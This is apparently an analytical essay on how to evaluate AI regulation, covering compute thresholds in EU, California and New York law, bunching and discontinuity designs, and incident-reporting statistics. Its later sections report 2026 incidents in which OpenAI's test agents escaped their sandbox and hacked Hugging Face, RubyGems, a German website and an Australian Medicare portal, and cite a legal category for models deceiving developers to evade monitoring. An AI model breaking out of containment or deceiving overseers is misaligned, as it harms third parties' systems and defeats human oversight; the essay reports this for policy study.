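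Publication makes this worse because journals are, by one estimate, over 30 times more likely to publish a significant result than an insignificant one. If a programme's true effect equals one standard error, an estimate must be at least 1.96 times the size of the true effect to count as significant, so readers who see only significant results would think the programme is about twice as effective as it is, or more.

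Results in criminal justice are roughly what the defenders would predict. A review of studies on concentrating police patrols in the places with the most crime found an average effect of 0.171 in studies without randomisation and 0.109 in randomised trials, on the same standardised scale. Drug courts also look less effective in more rigorous evaluations. These gaps are a reason for caution, but they don't prove that the weaker studies were biased, because those studies may have examined different places or more intensive programmes.

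Trials can also mislead. The first four trials of a family therapy for young offenders found large reductions in reoffending, and the therapy's inventor ran all four. A later analysis of 15 trials found a small average effect, which almost vanished after an adjustment for unpublished studies.

Ravallion is right that a biased study can be closer to the truth than a small trial, but evaluators rarely know how large the bias is. The defenders are therefore right to want a trial where one is feasible and large enough. Their argument doesn't justify studying a different policy when such a trial isn't possible.

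Ravallion proposes first choosing which policies to evaluate, perhaps even at random, and then finding the best method for each. This would reduce issue bias, because evaluators could not skip policies that are awkward to test. It would also test the ranking more fairly. At present, it is hard to tell whether a type of policy has few good evaluations because its effects are hard to measure or because evaluators preferred to study something else.

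## Compute thresholds: can a cut-off show what a rule does?

Compute thresholds look ideal for an evaluator because they are numerical cut-offs, which regression discontinuity needs. A sudden difference in safety between models just below and just above a threshold could be evidence that the legal duties work.

An evaluator could ask whether a threshold picks out the dangerous models, whether developers change what they build to stay below it, and whether the duties that apply above it reduce harm. These questions can have different answers, and a rule will achieve little or nothing if its duties are useless or if all the dangerous models fall below the threshold.

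### The thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the Act as amended up to 27 July 2026, with the same threshold. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* adds that the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission's AI Office.

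The Commission can designate a model below the EU's compute threshold, and Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the provider of a model above it can contest the presumption.

California's SB 53 starts at 10²⁶ operations, ten times higher. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other later changes to the model. The law also has a revenue cut-off. According to National Law Review, developers above the compute threshold whose revenue exceeds $500 million a year count as "large" and have extra duties.

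New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The original defined large developers by their spending on computing, but Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment replaced this with California's revenue test. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the act does not cover companies that only build applications on other companies' models.

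| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; large developers also publish a safety framework | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Much the same as California's | January 2027 |

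The American laws mainly require developers to publish information. An analysis for the California State Assembly points out that SB 53 sets no particular standard for these disclosures, so developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* interprets this as a way to gather evidence for later regulation. If so, the reports could be valuable even if they prevent no harm themselves, provided later legislators learn from them.

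### Whether the line selects the dangerous models

A false positive is a harmless model above the threshold, and a false negative is a dangerous model below it. Suppose 20 of 200 models are dangerous, and 30 models are above the threshold, including 15 of the dangerous ones. That makes 15 false positives and 5 false negatives. Raising the threshold would reduce the false positives but probably increase the false negatives.

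Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the main case for accepting such errors. Models trained with more compute tend to make better predictions, which tends to make them more capable, and more capable models can do more damage. None of these links is perfect, and Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". But officials can find out how much compute a model uses early and cheaply. One Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week, so training a model at the EU's threshold would take about 53,000 of these chips running for a week. A company has to plan a training run of that size in advance, and its cloud provider can confirm how much compute it used without seeing the model.

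Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the compute for a training run costs about $7 million at 10²⁵ FLOP and about $70 million at 10²⁶, so thresholds at these levels exempt most universities and small companies without a written exemption. Tests of what a model can do are a better guide to risk, but nobody can run them before the model exists. Heim and Koessler therefore want compute to be used as an "initial filter" to select which models to examine, and test results to be used to choose the safeguards those models need.

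On this view, a false positive does fairly little harm, because the developer of a harmless model only has to do some unnecessary testing. A false negative is worse, because it may mean that nobody examines the model.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, expects many risky models to fall below compute thresholds. Small models' best score on a public leaderboard rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts during training), easily outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion. Hooker also objects that compute doesn't measure safety work. Two models trained with the same number of operations fall on the same side of the threshold even if only one has had safety training.

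A small model trained on a lot of data can use more compute than a large one, so comparing models by parameter count is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it looks. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token (a fragment of text) in the training data. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens uses about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, while a 176-billion-parameter model trained on 400 billion tokens uses about 4.2 × 10²³.

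Hooker's example from biology is a stronger objection to compute thresholds. A US executive order, since revoked, set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological data. One protein model used about six times that much compute but did not clearly pose more risk than its predecessors, so it was probably a false positive. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data.

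Hooker disagrees with Heim and Koessler less than their conclusions suggest. All three accept that compute is a poor measure of risk and that regulators should add other measures. They disagree about whether compute is good enough to decide which models get any attention at all, which depends on how many dangerous models can be built below the threshold.

### What has changed since 2024

Developments since then have mostly supported Hooker. From about September 2024, developers learned to improve models greatly by following the main training run, called pre-training, with further training in reasoning through problems. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that this can achieve the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. The estimate is rough and depends on the benchmark, but a saving that large could move a model from well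 above the EU's line to below it.

Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, partly because later training usually used about 1 per cent as much. That share has since been growing quickly, which undermines their recommendation. California's definition is better suited to this change because it counts reinforcement learning.

Training thresholds also don't count the compute that developers and users spend when a model answers questions. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that increasing this compute could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it, although a GPT-4-level model may be unable to make good use of 100,000 times its normal amount. Counting this compute towards the threshold would create a new problem, because whether a model was covered would depend on how people used it.

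Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, is another way to get strong capabilities below a compute threshold, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out. New York's law originally covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), but the amended definition is based on training compute. EU guidelines add the larger model's compute to the distilled model's own to determine whether the distilled model counts as general-purpose.

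Some well-known models are probably below the EU's threshold. The forum post *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimates that two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, each used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in pre-training. These are an outsider's estimates and exclude later training. In *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, Epoch AI expects the most advanced models' capabilities to be widely available in less than a year. If a capability was dangerous in a large model, a smaller model that acquires it a year later may be a false negative, unless people have learned to defend against it by then. In that case, the large models that have it may no longer need special attention either.

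The number of models above each line has also been growing. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that about 30 models were above 10²⁵ and 2 above 10²⁶ in April 2025. To forecast growth, they projected how much computing the industry would use and divided it among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017–2023. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above the EU's line of 10²⁵ (90 per cent interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10²⁶ (45 to 148). The legal duties would not apply to all of these, because some are not sold in the EU or the United States. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models were expected to pass the EU's line in the coming months.

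A relative threshold would keep the number of covered models steadier. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that only 14 to 16 new models a year would be covered by a law that applied to every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Developers would also find it harder to keep their models just below a moving threshold. But a model could fall out of scope without becoming any less dangerous, because a competitor had trained a larger one.

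### Counting the mistakes

It is hard to measure how often any of these thresholds misclassifies models, because the law produces better evidence about models above the threshold than about those below it. The EU requires tests for systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, so its regulators should gradually learn which of those models are harmless. Below the threshold, most developers must document the tests they ran but don't have to look for systemic risks, so a dangerous model may go unnoticed until it causes harm.

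In the earlier example, the regulator would have test results for the 30 models above the line but not for the 170 below it. It could test a random sample of 40 of the 170. But since only 5 of the 170 are dangerous, the sample would miss all 5 about 26 per cent of the time. Testing the 40 with the best scores on public benchmarks would probably find more dangerous models, but the regulator could no longer use the result to estimate how common they are below the line.

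Even good tests would not show which models are dangerous, because they measure only what a model can do, and the harm also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well people can defend themselves. Two regulators with identical test results could therefore reasonably count different numbers of false positives.

### How to look for avoidance

Bunching is an unusually large number of units just on the favourable side of a legal cut-off. The best-known examples come from rules based on firm size. Many French labour rules start at 50 employees, and France has noticeably more firms with 49 employees than with 50. Firms have no obvious commercial reason to prefer 49, so the rules are the likely explanation.

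To measure bunching, an evaluator goes through these steps:

1. Count the firms in each narrow band of size, such as those with 45 employees, 46 employees and so on.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the counts well away from the cut-off, where the rule should make no difference.
3. Extend the curve across the cut-off to estimate how many firms each band would contain without the rule.
4. Compare this with the actual counts. If firms are staying small to avoid the rule, there should be too many just below the cut-off and too few just above it.

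This works well with thousands of firms. Suppose the curve predicts 1,200 firms just below the cut-off and the evaluator finds 1,600. A count like this typically varies by chance by about the square root of its expected value, here √1,200 ≈ 35. The excess of 400 is more than eleven times that, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

Now suppose the evaluator expects 12 AI models just below a compute threshold and finds 16. The excess is again a third, but it is only 4 models, and the count typically varies by about √12 ≈ 3.5 through chance alone. Even if no developer was avoiding the threshold, the evaluator would find 16 or more models about 16 per cent of the time. The count would have to reach at least 19 for the excess to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

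The calculation is also too optimistic. It treats the expected 12 as known, although the evaluator has to estimate it from a curve fitted to few models. And it treats the models as independent, although one company may release several that it developed together.

Developers could also bunch below the threshold by reporting low estimates of their compute. The EU allows these estimates an error of up to 30 per cent, according to Mondaq, so a developer that used 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP could report 0.98 × 10²⁵. There is a precedent in Gujarat, where auditors reported false readings just below the pollution limit. An evaluator who relied on reported compute could not tell whether a developer had trained a smaller model or chosen a counting method that gave a lower figure.

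Other kinds of avoidance would produce no bunching, such as distilling a model that is far below the line or keeping a large model out of Europe. A different cut-off applies to a company that modifies someone else's model. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the company may become a provider with its own duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. An evaluator could look for an unusual number of modifications just under a third, but would first need a list of modifications.

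Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that thresholds give developers a reason to use less compute, in addition to the commercial ones. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that any developer has acted on that incentive. The commercial reasons would also make avoidance hard to detect, because developers who use less compute to cut costs may end up below the threshold without having considered the law.

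### Why a fall in compute may not be avoidance

OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although every earlier GPT model had used more than the one before. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the month the EU's duties began, so someone comparing OpenAI's models before and after that date might conclude that the company used less compute because of the law.

Epoch AI explains the fall without mentioning regulation. OpenAI could improve its models more cheaply by expanding post-training, the training that follows pre-training. In Epoch's illustration, new techniques cut the pre-training spending needed for the same performance from $200 million to $20 million, with $2 million spent on post-training in both cases. Expanding post-training for a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more time, data and experiments, and OpenAI was under pressure from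 competitors. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an Epoch analyst who believes that OpenAI was alarmed to find GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a rival's smaller model.

The commercial explanation is convincing, but outsiders inferred it without knowing exactly how much compute either model used. It does not prove that regulation had no influence.

An evaluator could separate avoidance from ordinary efficiency gains by checking how models are distributed around the threshold. More efficient training methods should reduce compute for models of all sizes, whereas avoidance should mainly affect models that would otherwise have been slightly above the threshold. If avoidance is the cause, there should also be no bunching at 10²⁵ FLOP among developers who don't sell in Europe. With only a few models near the threshold, company documents may be more useful than counts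 of models. If documents showed that a company planned a run of 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and reduced it to 0.95 × 10²⁵ after consulting its lawyers, that would be strong evidence of avoidance for that model.

### Comparing models on either side of the line

The small number of models is a problem for regression discontinuity too. Suppose eight models on each side of the threshold are close enough to it to compare. By the earlier formula, a simple comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 1.4σ or more. Regression discontinuity needs more data than a simple comparison, because the evaluator also has to estimate how safety changes with compute on each side.

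Developers choose how much compute to use, which can bias a comparison of models above and below the threshold, however large the sample. If developers who expect their models to do badly in safety tests stay just below the threshold, the models below it will be more dangerous than those above it even if the duties achieve nothing, and an evaluator will credit the duties with the difference. If the most cautious companies stay below it instead, the duties will look less effective than they are.

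The evaluator may also put models on the wrong side, because many developers do not disclose their training compute. Suppose that a quarter of the models recorded on each side really belong on the other. Then 75 per cent of the group recorded above the line actually have the duties, and so do 25 per cent of the group recorded below it. The measured difference is only

0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5

of the true effect, so the evaluator needs four times as many models to detect it. The EU's line is blurred in another way as well, since a provider can contest its duties and the Commission can designate models below the line.

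Even exact figures would not help much if a company treats all its models alike. Suppose a developer has one model at 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another at 1.3 × 10²⁵. To meet its duties for the larger model, it hires a safety team and improves the security of its data centre, which makes both models safer. Comparing the models on either side of the threshold then shows no difference, although the duties worked. This problem is inherent in the American laws, because large developers' extra duties depend on the company's revenue, not on the individual model.

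The revenue test creates another cut-off that is easier to check and harder to manipulate. In principle, an evaluator could compare frontier developers with revenues just above and just below $500 million. But only two models were above 10²⁶ in April 2025, so there can't have been many such developers to compare, and the industry will have to grow a lot before there are enough near that line.

The harm itself may be too rare to compare. *California SB 53* (ETO AGORA, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Even if none of 16 models caused such a disaster, the chance per model could still be as high as 17 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Evaluators would have to measure something more common, such as how often a model helps with dangerous requests in a standard test, and then argue that it predicts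 disasters.

Some of the safety work would also have happened anyway. Hooker notes that in 2023, before the duties in any of these laws applied, Anthropic and OpenAI had published their own frameworks for managing the risks of larger models. Counting all the tests a company runs today as an effect of the law would therefore exaggerate that effect.

Even if an evaluator could solve all these problems, the result would apply only to models near the threshold. A company with a model at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP may have little in common with one that trains models with fifty times as much compute, and legislators worry most about the largest models.

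### Why the start dates do not create a control group

The different start dates look more promising. The EU's duties began in August 2025, California's in January 2026, and New York's will begin in January 2027. An evaluator might try to use New York in 2026 as a control group for California, in the same role as the restaurant districts where a kitchen rule started later.

But the same companies serve both states, usually with the same models. Suppose a company's model gives dangerous help in 10 out of every 1,000 attempts to misuse it. Because California now makes the company publish its safety practices, it improves the model, and the figure falls to 7. New Yorkers use the same model, so the figure falls to 7 there as well. The evaluator calculates

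(7 − 10) − (7 − 10) = 0

and concludes that the law did nothing, even though it reduced dangerous help by 30 per cent. The control group has been contaminated, because California's law has already treated it.

Comparing the whole world before and after January 2026 would avoid this problem but mix the law's effect with everything else that changed in AI that year, including the EU's duties. Developers that operate only in China are less likely to be contaminated, but they differ from American companies in so many ways that they make a poor control group.

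Start dates are more useful for studying what companies do separately in each place, such as delaying a product. This is why Italy's suspension of ChatGPT was worth studying. An evaluator could also check whether new models arrive later in Europe than elsewhere, though this would measure a drawback of the law rather than its effect on safety.

### What a change in the threshold could teach

A better opportunity to see what the rule does would come if the EU changed its threshold. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on their own companies, and that experts such as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In October 2025 the Commission's research centre published six reports on general-purpose AI. They cover the compute thresholds among other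 subjects, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. However, Bertuzzi found that the Commission had not committed to an update by April 2026.

If the EU had raised its compute threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP in April 2025, before the duties started, about 28 of the roughly 30 models above the threshold would have dropped out of scope. More would drop out if the EU raised it now. A company with no model above the new threshold would no longer have the extra duties, and an evaluator could check whether it then tested less than before. Companies with models still above the new threshold would be the comparison group.

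In this design, the Commission would choose the date and the threshold, not the developers, which is an advantage. The design would measure whether the duties make companies test their models, which is a step towards measuring harm. But companies that have long expected the change may never have built up much testing, just as the firms in Chemla and Hennessy's model based their investments on what they thought the government would do next. The effect of removing the duties would then look smaller than the effect of duties that companies expected to last.

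### Records that would make the questions answerable

Each question needs different records, and regulators could start collecting most of them without changing who has duties.

| Question | Useful records | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Does the line select the dangerous models? | Results of the same tests for models above the line and for a sample below it | Few comparable tests below the line |
| Do developers avoid the line? | Planned and actual compute for every model near it, counted in the same way | Undisclosed figures and inconsistent methods |
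| Do the duties reduce harm? | Each company's tests, security and failures before and after the duties began | No common baseline |

The EU is closest to having the records for a study of bunching. Under the provisions that Eduverse reproduces, the AI Office can ask most providers for documents about how they trained a model, even one below the threshold, and the Commission can prescribe a common way to calculate compute. But providers of openly released models don't have to supply these documents unless the model poses systemic risk, so the records would omit some models just below the threshold. The law also treats the documents as confidential. The AI Office could still publish the number of models in each compute band without naming them, but if a band had only two or three, competitors could probably guess which they were.

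Measuring harm would also require a baseline, which nobody can collect once the duties begin. New York still has until January 2027 to record what developers do before its law applies, but most of them will already have adapted to the rules in California and Europe. The EU can still collect a baseline for a change in its threshold if it starts before companies know what the new threshold will be.

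## Incident-reporting mandates: when the rule produces the data used to judge it

Evaluators of compute thresholds have no common record of harm, but incident reports could help create one. The laws that contain the thresholds also require developers to report serious incidents involving their models to an authority. A reporting mandate can change how many incidents developers notice and disclose, as well as how many occur, so the number of reports is an unreliable measure of the mandate's effect on incidents.

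### Who has to report what, and how fast

The EU imposes two separate reporting duties. One requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these providers sets reporting deadlines in days, which vary with the harm.

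The other EU duty requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software for choosing job applicants, to report incidents to national authorities. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed the main rules for these systems, so this duty will have little practical effect before December 2027.

California uses a narrower definition. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

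- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

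New York allows much less time than California. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports a 72-hour deadline, with detailed rules to come from a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. In the version the governor signed in December 2025, the 72 hours ran from when the developer determined that an incident had occurred, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. A developer that investigates slowly would therefore have longer to report.

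| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models with systemic risk | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Without undue delay | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Providers that sign it | AI Office | 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | Published July 2025 |
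| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of those systems | National authorities | 15 days at most, less for deaths and disrupted infrastructure | In practice December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
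| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | New state office | 72 hours | January 2027 |

### What officials have published so far

No official count of reports under these laws seems to be public yet. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first yearly report on critical safety incidents as due on 1 January 2027, with nothing filed so far.

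California's first count of reported incidents may well be close to zero, whatever has happened in the industry. In January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have trained a model above the state's compute threshold, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Two companies would file few reports if they had to report only deaths, injuries, catastrophes and a dangerous kind of deception.

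Later incident counts under California's law will be hard to compare because they can change for administrative reasons. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public, and its yearly report covers only incidents it has reviewed. The office may also let developers comply by following an equivalent federal rule, which need not require reports to California. If a large developer switched to a federal rule, California's count could fall without any change in safety.

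### Why reports can rise when safety improves

The basic problem is that

reports = incidents × reporting rate,

where the reporting rate is the share of incidents that someone both detects and reports. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents in the year before a mandate and developers report 10 per cent of them, which makes 100 reports. A year later there are only 800 incidents, but developers now report 20 per cent of them, which makes 160 reports. Safety has improved by a fifth, while the number of reports has risen by 60 per cent.

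The error can also go the other way. If incidents rise to 1,500 and the reporting rate falls to 5 per cent, there are only 75 reports, so a year with more incidents appears safer. An evaluator can tell from the change in reports whether incidents rose or fell only if they can put limits on how much the reporting rate changed. In the first example, knowing that the reporting rate had risen by more than 60 per cent would be enough to show that incidents had fallen.

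A change in the legal definition can have the same effect as a change in the reporting rate. If "incidents" includes events that the law doesn't cover, the formula becomes

reports = incidents × share covered × share detected × share reported.

Suppose there are 500 incidents and the law covers 20 per cent of them. If developers detect half of the covered incidents and report 80 per cent of those they detect, there are 500 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 reports. If legislators widen the definition to cover 60 per cent of the same 500 incidents, there are 120 reports.

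California may soon do something like this. After OpenAI's agents hacked another company, the governor asked state agencies in September 2026 how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The recommendations that followed in November included wider incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If the legislature agrees, the state should keep recording which reports would have met the old definition, because otherwise nobody will be able to compare the years before and after the change.

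OpenAI wants California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could break through another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Developers who monitor their models more closely will detect a larger share of incidents, so the requirement could increase the number of reports even if it made the models safer.

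The US Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, but four years later there was still no settled definition of what companies had to report, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Until there is one, some of the differences between companies' figures will reflect how their lawyers read the law.

### What older reporting systems have measured

Pilots, air traffic controllers and others in American aviation have been able to report safety problems confidentially since 1976. NASA, which doesn't enforce aviation rules, runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System and removes names before it shares the reports. The regulator normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. The system now gets roughly 100,000 reports a year.

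This is good evidence that people will report their own mistakes if they are protected, but it measures only reports. NASA warns that the number of reports on a problem cannot establish how common it is, because people choose whether to file them. The protection also gives pilots more reason to report accidentally breaking a rule than to report a confusing runway sign.

Accident investigators' separate records show that flying became much safer over the same decades. However, aircraft, training and collision warnings also improved. The reporting system started across the whole country at once, so there is no obvious comparison group to isolate its contribution.

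Research on hospitals has measured harm independently of reports. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured* (Classen et al., 2011) examined the records of 795 patients at three American hospitals. Reviewers looked for signs of trouble, such as a prescription for an antidote, and then checked whether treatment had harmed the patient. The study also counted harm using the hospitals' own voluntary reporting systems and a third method. Together, the three methods found 393 harmful events. The record review found 354 of them and the reporting systems found 4, a reporting rate of about 1 per cent.

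*Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting Systems* (2012), a report by the US health department's inspector general, found a similar problem with mandatory reporting. It used doctors' reviews of the records of a national sample of Medicare patients. For every 100 harmful events, about 12 met a state's criteria for reporting and only about 1 was reported to a state. The inspectors thought this was mainly because hospitals had failed to identify the events, rather than because they had hidden events they knew about. If AI developers are similar, heavier fines for failing to report would achieve less than better monitoring.

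The two hospital studies show that a reporting deadline is of limited use when nobody notices the event. Under the California statute published on Counsel Stack, hospitals must report an adverse event within five days of detecting it, or within 24 hours of detecting it if it is an urgent threat. Neither study compared hospitals with and without a mandate, so they did not estimate whether reporting makes patients safer.

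The closest thing to an estimate of a mandate's effect on harm comes from American data-breach laws, which require companies to notify people whose personal data they have lost. States adopted these laws in different years. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti compared changes in identity theft from 2002 to 2009 between states that had adopted a law and states that had not. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 per cent on average.

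"Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?" measured identity theft by the number of complaints consumers made to the Federal Trade Commission. This was much better than counting breach notices, which would have risen after each law passed even if the law had not reduced theft. But the laws could also increase complaints. A customer who gets a breach notice may check her bank statements, notice a theft and report it, which would make the law look less effective than it was.

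Differences between states may also understate the effect. A national company that has to notify its Californian customers may protect everyone's data better, just as an AI developer would usually improve the same model for every state. On the other hand, if states passed laws after an unusually bad year for identity theft, some of the later fall would have happened anyway. At most about 35 per cent of known identity thefts came from corporate breaches, so the laws would have reduced all identity theft by only about 0.35 × 6.1 = 2 per cent. Detecting an effect that small took many states, several years and a very common harm, none of which AI regulators have yet.

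### Finding the incidents that nobody reported

An evaluator can avoid the problem by measuring harm in records that the mandate doesn't affect. The study of California's safety inspections did this by using compensation claims instead of the injury logs that inspectors check. For AI, similar records might include insurance claims or companies' records of the intrusions they find in their own systems.

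Victims' records have gaps too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, detected and stopped the attack by OpenAI's agents without knowing whose agents they were. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face did this days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. A victim with poorer security might never have noticed the attack, and another might have noticed it but recorded it as an ordinary hack.

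Random audits would be more direct. Suppose auditors inspect a random quarter of developers' activity logs and recognise every incident in them. With 1,000 incidents one year and 800 the next, they would expect to find about 250 and then 200. If incidents are scattered independently through the logs, the standard error of the difference is

√(1,000 × 0.25 × 0.75 + 800 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 18.

The fall of 50 is about 2.7 standard errors, so the auditors would have a 78 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant improvement. With a tenth of the logs, the chance would be about 35 per cent. The auditors could also measure the reporting rate by checking whether the developer had already reported each incident they found.

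Auditors of AI developers would need access that SB 53 doesn't give them. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. California has since passed laws on independent verification and on a register of AI auditors, and the November recommendations would make independent testing mandatory. But to estimate how common incidents are, the auditors would have to choose logs at random, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution readings.

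The time between discovery and report is easier to measure. A regulator could use it to check whether developers meet their deadlines and to compare companies. But SB 53 doesn't require a report to include the date of discovery. It requires the date of the incident, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. IRMI, which publishes guidance on insurance and risk, lists the same four items for New York. Either state could add the date of discovery to its form.

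Even when dates are accurate, average delays can mislead. Suppose a company reports ten incidents a year, each found 5 days after it happened. Then it starts searching old logs, and finds and reports ten more that had gone unnoticed for 65 days. The average time from incident to discovery rises from 5 days to 35, although the company has become better at finding incidents, because the average leaves out incidents that are never found.

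Capture-recapture estimates the number of missing incidents from the overlap between two incomplete lists. Biologists developed it to count animals. Suppose one source lists 60 AI incidents, another lists 50, and 15 are on both lists. The second source found 15 of the first source's 60, or a quarter. If it also found a quarter of all incidents, its 50 imply a total of

60 × 50 / 15 = 200.

The two lists contain 60 + 50 − 15 = 95 different incidents, so about 105 would be missing from both. The estimate is imprecise because it depends on an overlap of only 15. A standard small-sample formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 130 to 260 for the total number of incidents.

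The method assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the other list. It also assumes that both sources cover the same kinds of incident over the same period, and that the evaluator can tell when two entries describe the same incident.

Public AI incident databases probably violate the independence assumption. The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit incidents, usually from news stories, and the OECD's incident monitor collects news articles automatically. Both are therefore likely to include well-known incidents and miss those that no journalist heard about.

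Suppose there are actually 200 incidents, of which 40 are famous. The first database still has 60 incidents, with 36 famous and 24 obscure, and the second still has 50 incidents, with 32 famous and 18 obscure. Even if inclusion in one database is independent of inclusion in the other within each group, about 29 famous incidents and 3 obscure ones will be in both. The estimate is then 60 × 50 / 32, or about 94, less than half the true number.

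Confidential reports from developers and public news stories might be a better pair of sources, although companies could try harder to keep an incident out of the news after reporting it confidentially. That would make the overlap too small and the estimate too high.

In California, only officials could match the reports, because researchers will see only combined figures with the companies' names removed. The Office of Emergency Services takes confidential reports from developers and the public through the same portal, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains, so it could check which incidents both groups reported. If officials miss 3 of 15 genuine matches, the estimate rises from 200 to 250, so they should record enough detail to recognise when two reports describe the same incident.

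### What the 2026 incidents reveal about timing

Several incidents in 2026 came to light in ways that had little to do with reporting mandates.

| Incident involving OpenAI's agents | When it happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, a service for sharing code | May | OpenAI did not report it, and it became public later |
| A hijacked German website | May | Reuters linked it to OpenAI months later |
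| An Australian Medicare portal | June | OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September |
| Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own test |

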